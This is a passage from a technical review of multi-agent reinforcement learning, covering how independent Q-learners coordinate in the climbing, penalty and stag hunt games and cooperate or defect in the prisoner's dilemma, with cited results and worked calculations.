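Claus and Boutilier expected a penalty of −100 to make the outcome with a reward of 2 virtually certain. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, found that the result depends on how quickly exploration declines. They trained independent Q-learners on the penalty game with k = −100, starting from a temperature of 5,000 and multiplying it by a fixed factor after each round. They tested each temperature schedule in 1,000 runs of 3,000 rounds.

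| Factor per round | Round in which the temperature falls below 1 | Runs that ended at a best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 848 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 1,700 | 84.0% |
| 0.997 | 2,835 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | After the run ends | 73.4% |

With fast cooling, the agents stopped exploring before they had tried the good combinations often enough. With the slowest schedule, the temperature was still about 12 at the end, so the agents were still exploring heavily when the researchers checked which actions they rated best. With a cooling factor of 0.995, it made little difference whether the temperature started at 100 or 500.

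In the climbing game, independent Q-learners reached the best joint payoff, 11, in only 16% of 500 runs, even after Matignon and colleagues had tuned the exploration schedule by trial and error. A baseline's failure in the penalty game may therefore be due more to its settings than to independent learning, but failure in the climbing game is harder to fix by tuning.

### The stag hunt

In a *stag hunt*, two players choose between hunting stag and hunting hare. Suppose each gets 4 if both hunt stag, a player who hunts stag alone gets 0, and a player who hunts hare always gets 3. Both players like hunting stag together best, and neither can gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. This is still not a common-reward game, because one player can get 3 while the other gets 0.

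Against a partner that chooses at random, stag averages 2 and hare averages 3. Game theorists call hare *risk-dominant* in this game. In a symmetric game with two actions and two matching equilibria, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner equally likely to choose either. A Q-learner with a randomly exploring partner estimates this average, so it comes to prefer hare for the same reason that climbing-game agents come to prefer Safe. Unlike two agents playing Safe, however, two hare hunters are already at an equilibrium, so neither can gain by switching alone.

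*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) gives general conditions for such a game. Hunting stag together must give a player the highest reward, and hunting it alone the lowest. Hunting hare must give at least as much reward when the partner hunts stag as when both hunt hare. Let G be the reward a player gains by choosing stag over hare when its partner hunts stag, and L the reward it loses by the same choice when its partner hunts hare. Stag is better only if the partner hunts stag with a probability above L/(L + G). In the example, L is 3 and G is 1, so the threshold is 75%.

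If both players start with expectations above the threshold, both hunt stag, and each successful hunt raises those expectations further. If both start below it, they end up hunting hare. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on the details of how they learn.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the stag hunt with policy-gradient learners rather than Q-learners. Hunting stag together gave each player 2 and hunting hare gave 1, while the payoff for hunting stag alone varied. When that payoff is 0, stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag more than 50% of the time. When it is −4, the threshold rises to 83%. Self-interested pairs did worse as the payoff for hunting stag alone fell.

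The agents did better when one agent's reward was the average of both agents' rewards. In the example above, this change lowers that agent's threshold from 75% to 37.5%, because it now gets 1.5 whenever the two choose differently, instead of 0 for hunting stag alone and 3 for choosing hare. Averaging the second agent's reward as well added little. A single agent with averaged rewards had less influence in a group of five who all played one another, but it helped a great deal as the hub of a star-shaped network.

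Exploration can also make the good outcome hard to find. Peysakhovich and Lerer built a grid version of the stag hunt in which the stag ran away from the agents. The agents never learned to hunt it, because two agents moving at random seldom reached the stag at the same moment.

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) used a stag hunt with a lower threshold. Each player gets 3 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter gets 0. L and G are both 1, so the threshold is 50% and neither action is risk-dominant. The study paired three kinds of agent for 50,000 rounds: ordinary Q-learners, learners with a human-like aversion to losses, and fixed agents that worked out their choice from the payoff table.

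Most pairs ended up hunting stag. An ordinary memoryless Q-learner did so with a partner that always hunted stag and with two of the three versions of the loss-averse learner, but two ordinary Q-learners settled on hare. The lower threshold helps explain why pairs could learn to hunt stag, but it can't explain this exception, since every pair had the same payoffs. The experiment also doesn't show that loss aversion helps, because the loss-averse learners also kept values for joint actions and tracked their partner's behaviour, as Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners did.

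### Five causes of failed coordination

Matignon and colleagues divide the difficulties of independent learners in common-reward games into five causes, several of which can occur in the same game.

*Pareto-selection* is the problem of choosing between equally good equilibria when combining actions from different ones gives a worse outcome. In the penalty game, Left and Right are both sensible choices, but if one agent picks Left and the other picks Right, they receive the penalty, k. If k were 10, all four combinations of Left and Right would give the same reward and the problem would disappear.

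*Non-stationarity* appears in the climbing game when the second agent switches from Safe to Middle. The value of Middle to the first agent rises from 0 to 7, although the rules have not changed.

*Stochasticity* means that the game itself is random. In one version of the climbing game, playing Middle together gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always 7. An agent that plays Middle and gets 0 cannot tell whether it was unlucky or its partner played Safe.

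*Alter-exploration* is the disturbance that one agent's exploration causes in another agent's learning, and it grows with the number of agents. If each agent explores in 10% of rounds, at least one agent is exploring in 19% of rounds when there are two agents, and in 65% when there are ten.

Suppose both agents in the climbing game have settled on Middle but use epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1. The second agent then plays High in about 3% of rounds, and the first agent receives −30 if it plays Middle in those rounds. The first agent's average is 5.5 for Middle and 5.8 for Safe, so it goes back to Safe even though its partner still prefers Middle. The pair can stay on Middle, with its payoff of 7, only if ε is below about 0.08.

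An equilibrium is *shadowed* when one agent's mistake can lead to a lower payoff than any single agent's mistake would at some other joint action. In the climbing game, one agent's mistake can turn 11 or 7 into −30. When both agents play Safe, which pays 5, one agent's change can lower the payoff only to 0, so this joint action shadows both equilibria. Shadowing is a property of the payoffs, whereas relative overgeneralisation is what a learner does when it averages over them.

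### Learners that discount bad results

If a partner's exploration causes most bad results, an agent can do better by giving those results less weight. Three well-known variants of Q-learning do this while keeping the learner independent.

*Distributed Q-learning*, mentioned earlier as a method that ignores bad results, uses an update that Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed in 2000:

Q(s, a) ← max { Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, b) }

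In the climbing game, the first agent's values rise to 11 for High, 7 for Middle and 6 for Safe, and penalties never lower them. The second agent also comes to rate High at 11, so both choose it. A further rule solves the Pareto-selection problem by letting an agent change its policy only when its current action is no longer among the best-rated. In the penalty game, both agents first receive a reward of 10 in the same round, so they settle on matching actions and keep them.

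*Hysteretic Q-learning*, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, lowers Q-values more slowly than it raises them. It uses the ordinary learning rate α when a result is better than expected and a smaller rate β when it is worse. Suppose the discount factor is 0 and an agent that values High at 11 receives a reward of −30. An ordinary Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the value to 6.9, while a hysteretic learner with β = 0.01 would lower it only to 10.6.

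*Lenient* Q-learning starts out optimistic and becomes less so with experience. In Panait and colleagues' version, each action has its own temperature, which falls by 0.5% every time the agent chooses that action. The agent always learns from a reward above its current estimate, but ignores a lower one with a probability that depends on the action's temperature. With their settings, it ignores about 99% of low rewards after 1,000 tries of an action, 59% after 1,380 and less than 10% after 1,800.

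The table shows how often each method ended at the best outcome in three versions of the climbing game. It also includes recursive FMQ, a method by Matignon and colleagues that rates each action somewhere between its average and its highest reward, depending on how often the highest reward occurs.

| Method | Fixed payoffs | Middle–Middle pays 14 or 0 | Every payoff random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16% | Not tested | Not tested |
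| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | Not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Lenient Q-learning | 99.2% | 99.9% | 93.5% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

The lenient results come from Panait and colleagues, who ran 7,500 rounds per trial, and the rest from Matignon and colleagues, who ran between 1,000 and 5,000, so small differences between the two sets mean little. But with fixed payoffs, the improvement over ordinary Q-learning is too large to be explained by the number of rounds. It shows that independent learners can reach the payoff of 11 without observing their partners.

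### Why noise misleads an optimistic learner

Optimism fails when low rewards come from the game itself. In the version where playing Middle together gives a reward of 14 or 0, a distributed Q-learner keeps the 14 and discards every 0. It then values Middle at 14 and High at 11, although Middle averages only 7. More experience can't correct the error, because the update never lowers a value.

A hysteretic learner makes the same mistake to a lesser degree. If both agents keep playing Middle, Middle's Q-value settles where the average rise equals the average fall. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, that value is about 12.7, still above the reward of 11 for High. Raising β to half of α would lower it to 9.3, but would also give more weight to the penalties that discourage learners from choosing High.

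Lenient learners can recover because their optimism about an action wears off as they use it. Panait and colleagues followed one pair in the version where every payoff is random. Both agents first rated Middle at about 14 and played it often. Frequent play lowered Middle's temperature, so they began to count its zeros and their estimate of its value dropped. They had tried High less often and were still lenient about it, so their estimate for High rose and both moved to it.

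Lenient learners need suitable settings for how leniency and exploration each decline. Matignon and colleagues left them out of their tests because they found this tuning too difficult. The version they reviewed also worked only in games with one state.

Noisy payoffs are harder to interpret when there are more agents. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to groups of two to five agents. With fixed payoffs and a well-chosen exploration schedule, ordinary Q-learning found a best outcome in every run at every group size. With random payoffs, it succeeded in 98% of runs with three agents but only 6% with four and 10% with five. Hysteretic learners succeeded in 14% of runs with four agents and 56% with five, while recursive FMQ succeeded in more than 90% in both cases.

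In games with several states, optimism can help agents cooperate but also lead to more penalties. Matignon and colleagues had two predators chase a randomly moving prey on a 10-by-10 grid. One predator had to move onto the prey while the other stood next to it, and they received a penalty of 50 if they collided or attacked without support. Hysteretic learners ended with about 40 captures per 1,000 steps and distributed learners with about 25, while ordinary Q-learners made the fewest. But distributed learners also incurred 6,109 penalties in the last 1,000 test trials, compared with 2,325 for ordinary Q-learners.

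Ordinary Q-learning did comparatively well in a task with 270 agents, each controlling one small actuator in a surface that moved an object. After 300 trials, the agents moved the object to its goal in about 20 steps, although the best policy would need roughly three. Distributed learners failed to coordinate because the actuators sometimes acted at random. Ordinary averaging is a poor way to find a risky equilibrium, but it does account for noise and penalties.

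### Separating bad luck from poor coordination

Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two sources of bad results. They turned the climbing game into a grid task in which two firefighters, each controlled by its own deep Q-network, pick up one piece of equipment apiece and then meet at a fire. The reward is 0.8 for two explosive devices, 0.6 for two fire extinguishers and 0.4 for two fire blankets. If one agent brings an explosive and the other an extinguisher, both receive −1.

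With fixed rewards, lenient networks and the more optimistic hysteretic networks largely overcame relative overgeneralisation. Hysteretic networks that lowered their value estimates at 90% of the rate they raised them drifted towards the blankets. In a noisy version, two extinguishers earned a reward of 1 in 60% of cases and 0 otherwise, which drew the more optimistic hysteretic networks towards extinguishers.

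Lenient networks handled noise better but had trouble in larger environments. They kept a separate temperature for each combination of observation and action, and many of these temperatures took a long time to cool. Faster cooling made the agents stop being lenient too early, while they were still failing to coordinate.

Palmer and colleagues' own method keeps an interval of acceptable total rewards, called a *negative update interval*, for each equipment choice. The top of the interval is the highest reward the agent has seen with that choice. The bottom starts at the same level and moves down gradually, only after episodes that earn close to the maximum. If an episode's reward falls too far below the range of recent results or below the bottom of the interval, the agent leaves the whole episode out of its replay buffer. Ideally, the agent discards the −1 that follows a mismatch and keeps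 the 0 that two extinguishers sometimes earn, so it can learn that two extinguishers truly average 0.6. Agents using this method mostly chose the explosives in both the fixed and noisy versions, although a few runs failed when every reward was random.

The method depends on the two kinds of bad result having rewards that don't overlap. If two extinguishers sometimes earned −1, the agent could not tell this from a mismatch by looking at the reward. The agent also has to know which high-level choice each episode represents. Palmer and colleagues recorded which equipment the agent had picked up, but many tasks have no such obvious label.

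Letting agents see each other can make coordination easier. In one layout, the firefighters could watch each other choose equipment, so the second to choose could match the first. Several hysteretic learners rarely found the best combination when they chose in isolation, but found it much more often in this layout.

### Rules that favour the best equilibrium

Other independent rules find the best outcome by making agents more likely to try other actions when their rewards are low. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which an agent is either content or discontent. A content agent nearly always repeats its action, and a discontent one chooses at random. When an agent is discontent or has just changed its action, its next reward determines how likely it is to become content. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a noise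 level of 0.01, a reward of 1 always makes it content, a reward of 0.5 does so one time in ten, and a reward of 0 does so one time in a hundred.

As the noise level approaches zero, the agents spend almost all their time at the joint action with the highest total reward, provided their rewards depend on one another's actions in a suitable way. Zhang and colleagues extend such rules to games with several states by using the Q-values of joint actions as each state's payoffs.

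The guarantee comes with very slow exploration. With two agents and a noise level of 0.01, a content agent experiments at most once in 10,000 rounds on average. In a climbing game rescaled to rewards between 0 and 1, the reward of 7 becomes 0.90, which is enough to make a discontent agent content about 64% of the time. Agents can therefore spend a long time at the cell with reward 7 before they find the one with reward 11 and stay there.

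## Why do learners without memory usually defect, and why do they sometimes cooperate?

In the prisoner's dilemma, defection always earns more against a partner who doesn't react to the other player's moves. Players who meet repeatedly can support cooperation by responding to each other, so that a player who defects now loses its partner's cooperation later. A memoryless learner can't do this because its policy can't depend on what its partner did last round. *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) points out that mutual defection in every round is therefore the only equilibrium for two such learners, even if the game never ends.

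Two memoryless learners that settle down with accurate Q-values should both defect, because each has found the best reply to the other, and that reply is defection. In Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites's 1996 experiments, memoryless learners always came to defect. In several later studies, learners didn't settle down with accurate Q-values, and some pairs cooperated most of the time.

### How two learners' estimates become coupled

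Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how this can happen. In their game, two players each have two dollars and decide whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally even if only one of them paid in. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2g, and mutual defection pays each 2. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets g and the defector gets 2 + g. Defecting earns a player 2 − g more, whatever the other does, so a higher g shrinks the advantage of defecting but never removes it.

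The players are epsilon-greedy Q-learners that update only the value of the action they just played. With ε = 0.1, a learner updates its preferred action's value in 95% of rounds and the other action's value in 5%.

Suppose g is 1.8 and both learners prefer to cooperate, which earns each of them 3.6 a round. Occasionally one explores defection and earns 3.8, so its Q(D) gradually rises above its Q(C). If this happens to A first, A starts to defect, and B's reward for cooperating drops from 3.6 to 1.8. B's Q(C) soon falls below its Q(D), so B defects too, and each learner now earns 2. Their Q(D) values fall quickly because they defect in almost every round, while their Q(C) values hardly change because they rarely cooperate. Q(D) soon drops below Q(C) for both learners, and they return to cooperation at nearly the same time.

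Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the learners' estimates *spontaneous coupling*. The learners explore independently, but each mostly tries cooperation while the other is cooperating and defection while the other is defecting. Each therefore ends up comparing 3.6 with 2, which makes cooperation look better. It should compare the two actions against the same choice by its partner. Defection is then better in both cases, earning 3.8 instead of 3.6 when the partner cooperates and 2 instead of 1.8 when the partner defects.

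To find out when the cycles persist, Banchio and Mantegazza let the learning steps become very small and very frequent, so that the randomness averages out and the Q-values follow differential equations. They also assumed that both learners start with the same Q-values. In this limit the cycles shrink to a point where Q(C) and Q(D) are equal, and this cooperative outcome exists only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

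The table gives this limit for four values of g. It also gives the share of time the learners prefer cooperation at ε = 0.1, calculated from Banchio and Mantegazza's formula.

| g | ε must be below | Time preferring cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10 (just under) | None |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 99% |

At g = 1.8, a learner would have to choose at random in two-thirds of rounds to rule out cooperation, but most experimenters set ε to 0.1 or less. Even with less exploration than that limit, learners that start with low Q-values can end in permanent defection. Banchio and Mantegazza started their simulated learners with Q-values higher than any they could earn, which favours cooperation.

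In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in a game where cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner b. Cooperation can appear if ε is below 1 − √(c/b). In Banchio and Mantegazza's game, c is 2 − g and b is g, so the two formulas are identical.

Equal starting values are a strong assumption, because two learners that start alike stay alike once the randomness has averaged out, as in shared-table self-play. *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) argues that spontaneous coupling depends on this symmetry, because both learners must return to cooperation together. However, Banchio and Mantegazza's simulated learners had separate tables and explored independently, and they cooperated for close to the amount of time the formula predicts.

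### Cycles between unequal learners

*Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) had already reported similar cycles without assuming that the learners were alike. It covers epsilon-greedy learners with tiny learning steps in all types of two-player, two-action games. The learners converge to an equilibrium if no joint action gives both players a higher payoff than an equilibrium does. When such a joint action exists, as in the prisoner's dilemma, they may never converge.

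Their prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which makes it equivalent, apart from scale, to Banchio and Mantegazza's game with g = 1.5. With ε = 0.1, the two learners averaged payoffs of about 2.75 and 2.45, compared with 1 each at equilibrium. Their behavior went through four phases. Both cooperated until exploration led one of them to defect, which lowered the other's Q-values. They then alternated between mutual cooperation and one-sided defection. Once the exploited learner's Q-values had fallen far enough, it began to defect too, and soon afterwards both returned to cooperation.

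The last phase can also end in permanent defection. While both learners defect, each learner's Q(C) and Q(D) can both fall, and if Q(C) falls faster, the learner continues to prefer defection. With these payoffs and ε = 0.1, Wunder and colleagues' formula implies that this happens once a learner's two values are both below about 1.2. Low starting values can therefore lead straight to defection.

### Defection traps

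Mutual defection can be hard to escape, especially for learners that learn slowly or explore little. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, used a game that pays 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2.5 for defecting on a cooperator and −0.5 for cooperating with a defector. The learners started with a slight preference for defection. The table shows how often they escaped mutual defection within 10,000 rounds.

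| Learning rate | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 20% | 47% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

A learner that tries cooperation alone gets −0.5, which reinforces its preference for defection. To escape mutual defection, both learners must try cooperation in the same round, which happens about once in 400 rounds at ε = 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.95, Q(C) needs at least two of these joint attempts to overtake Q(D) at a learning rate of 0.5, and at least nine at a rate of 0.1. Any solo attempts in between undo some of the progress.

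Fast learning and frequent exploration also make cooperation break down sooner. At a learning rate of 0.5 and ε = 0.2, every pair escaped mutual defection, but the learners cooperated in only about 7% of rounds. The best settings Compte tried produced cooperation in 18% of rounds.

Outside the trap, the learners alternated between joint cooperation and what Compte calls disorganised phases, which mix one-sided cooperation and mutual defection. As long as a learner's higher Q-value is between 1 and 2, mutual defection lowers Q(D), which moves the learner towards cooperation. One-sided defection moves both learners towards defection, because it raises the defector's Q(D) and lowers the cooperator's Q(C). Over a disorganised phase, these changes bring the two learners' preferences closer together, so both may switch to cooperation at once. But mutual defection also lowers their Q-values towards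 1, where it no longer moves them towards cooperation. If the phase lasts too long, the learners fall back into the trap.

Compte notes that escape is impossible in Banchio and Mantegazza's continuous version because their learners never explore at the same moment. Banchio and Mantegazza also started their learners with high values and showed that cooperation can last, while Compte started with low values and showed how hard cooperation is to reach.

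### When exploration becomes very rare

Another approach, *stochastic stability*, finds where learners spend almost all their time in the very long run when the learning rate stays fixed and exploration approaches zero. This depends on which outcome is harder to leave.

Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that epsilon-greedy learners end in mutual defection at every learning rate and with any prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Learners can leave the most stable form of mutual defection only if both explore in the same round, which has probability proportional to ε². They can leave mutual cooperation through a series of rounds in which only one of them explores, and each such round has probability proportional to ε. As ε shrinks, escapes from defection become far rarer than escapes from cooperation. Xu and Zhao extended the result to learners that value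 future rewards and to a wider class of games, and concluded that cooperation in simulations comes from too little exploration.

Boltzmann learners can behave differently, because they are less likely to explore an action the lower they rate it. Waltman and Kaymak worked out the case with a learning rate of 1, where each Q-value is simply the last payoff from that action. To leave mutual defection, both learners must choose an action that they rate P − S lower. To leave mutual cooperation, only one learner has to choose an action that it rates R − P lower. Cooperation therefore prevails if

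R − P > 2(P − S)

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both sides of the condition equal 2. In this tie, the learners cooperate a third of the time. Dolgopolov extended the condition to lower learning rates, at which learners may need several joint explorations to stop defecting. At a low enough learning rate, Boltzmann learners always defect too.

Waltman and Kaymak also ran simulations of 500,000 rounds in which exploration gradually declined towards zero. The table shows how many of 50 pairs were cooperating at the end.

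| Exploration | T, R, P, S | Learning rate 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 10, 9, 1, 0 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Boltzmann | 10, 9, 2, 0 | 1 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| Boltzmann | 10, 6, 2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 10, 9, 1, 0 | 48 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 10, 9, 2, 0 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 10, 6, 2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Boltzmann results fit Dolgopolov's condition well. In the second row, for example, the condition predicts defection at a learning rate of 0.05 and cooperation at the three higher rates. In the third row, the rates of 0.5 and 1 both give an exact tie.

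The epsilon-greedy results match the theory only at high learning rates. With payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0 and a learning rate of 0.05, 48 of the 50 pairs were cooperating, although the theory predicts that all eventually defect. Xu and Zhao's simulations of price competition also differed from their theorem. With a small, constant exploration rate, learners reached the equilibrium price only when the discount factor was below about 0.75, although the theorem also covers higher discount factors.

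The theories disagree partly because they take their limits in a different order. Wunder and colleagues first let the learning steps become tiny, then found that cooperative spells last for a time proportional to 1/ε, so cooperation predominates as ε approaches zero. Dolgopolov keeps the steps at a fixed size and allows unlimited time. Each time a pair leaves cooperation, it may fall into the defection trap, which is very hard to leave when exploration is rare. With a low learning rate, however, a pair may cooperate for all 500,000 rounds of a simulation without falling into the trap, so the long-run theorem is a poor guide to runs of ordinary length.

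### Is this cooperation?

Banchio and Mantegazza regard spontaneous coupling as a form of collusion because its outcomes look like those of firms that punish one another for undercutting. When learner A defects, however, B follows because B's own reward for cooperating has dropped, not to punish A. B would also defect if bad luck had lowered that reward, and neither learner estimates how its partner will respond. Geng and colleagues likewise attribute this kind of cooperation to insufficient exploration and biased estimates, since defection is still the better action.

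A partner that always defected would gain only briefly. With the usual payoffs, a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0, a learner that values cooperation at 2.85 would lower that value below 1 after cooperating with the defector 21 times, and would then defect too.

A partner that could work out the learner's Q-values could average 4 a round, instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation, by alternating between cooperating and defecting while the learner prefers cooperation. The learner would average 1.5, still more than the 1 it gets from mutual defection. Whenever exploration raised the learner's Q(D) above its Q(C), the partner could defect until Q(D) fell back below Q(C), then resume alternating.

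Even an ordinary Q-learner can exploit a partner that cooperates too readily. Compte had one learner in a pair add a fixed bonus to cooperation when choosing its actions. A bonus of about 2% raised joint cooperation from 16% to 39% of rounds, and both learners earned more. With a bonus of about 8%, both learners cooperated in only 19% of rounds, and the ordinary learner earned 1.89 a round, mostly by defecting while its partner cooperated.

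### Updating the action not played

Spontaneous coupling disappears if the learners update both Q-values after every round. Each learner updates the Q-value of the action it played with the reward it received, and the Q-value of the other action with the reward it would have received for that action against the same move by its partner. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that, whatever learning method its partner uses, such a learner comes to prefer the dominant action, which is defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

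With the usual payoffs, a round in which the partner cooperates moves Q(C) towards 3 and Q(D) towards 5, plus the same discounted future value for both. If the partner defects, the rewards are 0 and 1. Both values move at the same rate, so Q(D) minus Q(C) moves towards 2 when the partner cooperates and 1 when the partner defects. This means that once Q(D) is higher, it stays higher. In the five-round example at the start of this report, both learners would have had a Q(C) of 2.40 and a Q(D) of 4.00 after cooperating in round 1, and would have preferred to defect from round 2 onwards.

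An ordinary independent learner can't make this update because it sees only the reward for the action it played. It would also need to know the payoff table to work out its partner's move and the reward the other action would have earned. Two memoryless learners with that information would lose the cooperation they can sustain without it.

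## What can they learn once they remember the last round?

Memoryless learners can cooperate only while their Q-values are inaccurate, but memory-one learners can cooperate with accurate Q-values because each can respond to what its partner did last round. Defecting can therefore reduce a learner's long-term reward.

A memory-one learner's policy names a preferred action for each of its four states, which makes 16 possible policies and 256 possible pairs of policies for two learners. Five of the 16 matter most here:

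| Policy | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the learner defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its own last move after one of the two higher payoffs, T or R, and switches after P or S, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same choice.

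### Three equilibria

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked each of the 16 policies by assuming that both players used it, calculating the true long-run value of each action in each state, and seeing whether the policy always picked the better action. Always defect passes at any discount factor. Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift pass if the players value the future enough, and the other 13 fail except in special cases such as exact ties.

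This test is stricter than the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium, because a policy must be right even in states the pair would never reach without exploration. Q-learners explore, so they visit those states and update their values there.

Usui and Ueda considered only pairs in which both players use the same policy. Meylahn and Janssen (2022), in *Limiting Dynamics for Q-Learning with Memory One...*, looked for every possible equilibrium pair and found no others in the prisoner's dilemma. They also studied the stag hunt and the hawk-dove game, in which the worst outcome is for both players to be aggressive. Win-stay lose-shift was the only pair that could be an equilibrium in all three games.

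### How patient the players must be

Suppose two players use win-stay lose-shift and both cooperated in the last round. If one now defects, their choices differ, so both defect in the next round. Their choices then match, so both go back to cooperating.

| | This round | Next round | Every later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating | R | R | R |
| Defect once | T | P | R |

The later rounds are identical, so cooperating is better if R + γR is greater than T + γP. Rearranged, this gives

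γ > (T − R)/(R − P)

The same comparison applies after mutual defection, because the partner will cooperate then too. After the players choose differently, the partner will defect, and defecting is better at any discount factor.

Under grim trigger, one defection ends cooperation for good, so a player who defects gets T once and P in every later round. Cooperating is better if γ > (T − R)/(T − P). This threshold is always lower than the one for win-stay lose-shift, because a permanent loss deters defection more than a loss lasting one round.

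| T, R, P, S | Grim trigger needs γ above | Win-stay lose-shift needs γ above |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 (impossible) |
| 5, 4, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 6, 4, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Under the usual payoffs, win-stay lose-shift is not an equilibrium. A player that always defects against it gets 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, the same as mutual cooperation gives. Since the 5 comes first, defecting is better at any discount factor below 1. Raising R, the reward for mutual cooperation, from 3 to 4 makes win-stay lose-shift an equilibrium even for fairly impatient players.

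*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) gives the same condition for win-stay lose-shift, but once prints it with T − P in the numerator. This is a misprint because it would require a discount factor above 1 in every prisoner's dilemma.

Usui and Ueda tested their results with a Q-learner facing a partner with a fixed policy, using payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0. Against win-stay lose-shift, the learner adopted the same policy at a discount factor of 0.9 and always defected at 0.2, as predicted. Against grim trigger, it learned grim trigger at both discount factors, although it should have defected at 0.2.

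The learner made this mistake because it could try defecting after mutual cooperation only once in each run. Its first defection made the partner defect permanently. With a learning rate of 0.2, that one trial raised the Q-value from 0 to about 1.2, far below the true value of 6.25. When Usui and Ueda made the partner choose the wrong action 1% of the time, cooperation occasionally restarted, and the learner gained enough experience to find the right policy.

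### Why tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium

Tit-for-tat is probably the best-known policy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it is not a best reply to itself in every state. A tit-for-tat partner copies the learner's last move, so if the learner cooperated last round, the partner will cooperate now, whatever it did itself. The learner's best action must therefore be the same in both states where it cooperated. But tit-for-tat cooperates in one of them and defects in the other, so it can be optimal in both only if the two actions are equally good.

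After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other. Each gets 5 and 0 alternately, an average of 2.5 a round. The exploited player could restore mutual cooperation, worth 3 a round, by ignoring the defection once.

A learner's behavior against a fixed tit-for-tat partner depends on its discount factor. Usui and Ueda's results imply that, with the usual payoffs, the learner should always cooperate if its discount factor is above two-thirds, alternate between cooperating and defecting if it is between one-quarter and two-thirds, and always defect if it is below one-quarter. If the partner is also learning, unconditional cooperation won't last, because the partner can do better by defecting against it.

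### What exploration does to cooperation

Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift both lead to full cooperation if the players start by cooperating and never explore, but they behave very differently when the players explore. With ε = 0.1, at least one player departs from its policy in about 10% of rounds.

For a grim trigger pair, any such departure ends mutual cooperation, which restarts only if both players explore in the same round, about once in 400 rounds. In the long run, both cooperate in only about 2.5% of rounds. A win-stay lose-shift pair usually returns to cooperation two rounds after a defection, so both players cooperate in about 82% of rounds.

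Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, worked out how exploration changes the thresholds. Their learners used Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning whose update uses the average value of the learner's next action, including exploration, instead of the value of the best one. With payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, their formula gives a threshold for win-stay lose-shift of 0.33 without exploration, 0.41 at ε = 0.1 and 0.52 at ε = 0.2.

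Exploration also puts an upper limit on the discount factor that sustains grim trigger, about 0.97 for these payoffs at ε = 0.1. Above it, a player is patient enough to keep cooperating after a breakdown, even though this lowers its payoff by 1 each round, because its partner will eventually cooperate while exploring and mutual cooperation can then resume.

### How starting values can lead to cooperation

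Whenever win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium, always defect is one too, so we can't predict from the thresholds which of the two a pair of learners will reach. Bertrand and colleagues proved that learners can move from always defecting to win-stay lose-shift if their starting Q-values are optimistic enough. The proof covers self-play in which both players share one Q-table, updated once a round from the first player's experience.

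The experiments used the public goods game from the previous section with g = 1.8, which gives payoffs of 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8. The learning rate was 0.1 and the discount factor was 0.6, which makes permanent mutual cooperation worth 9 and permanent mutual defection worth 5.

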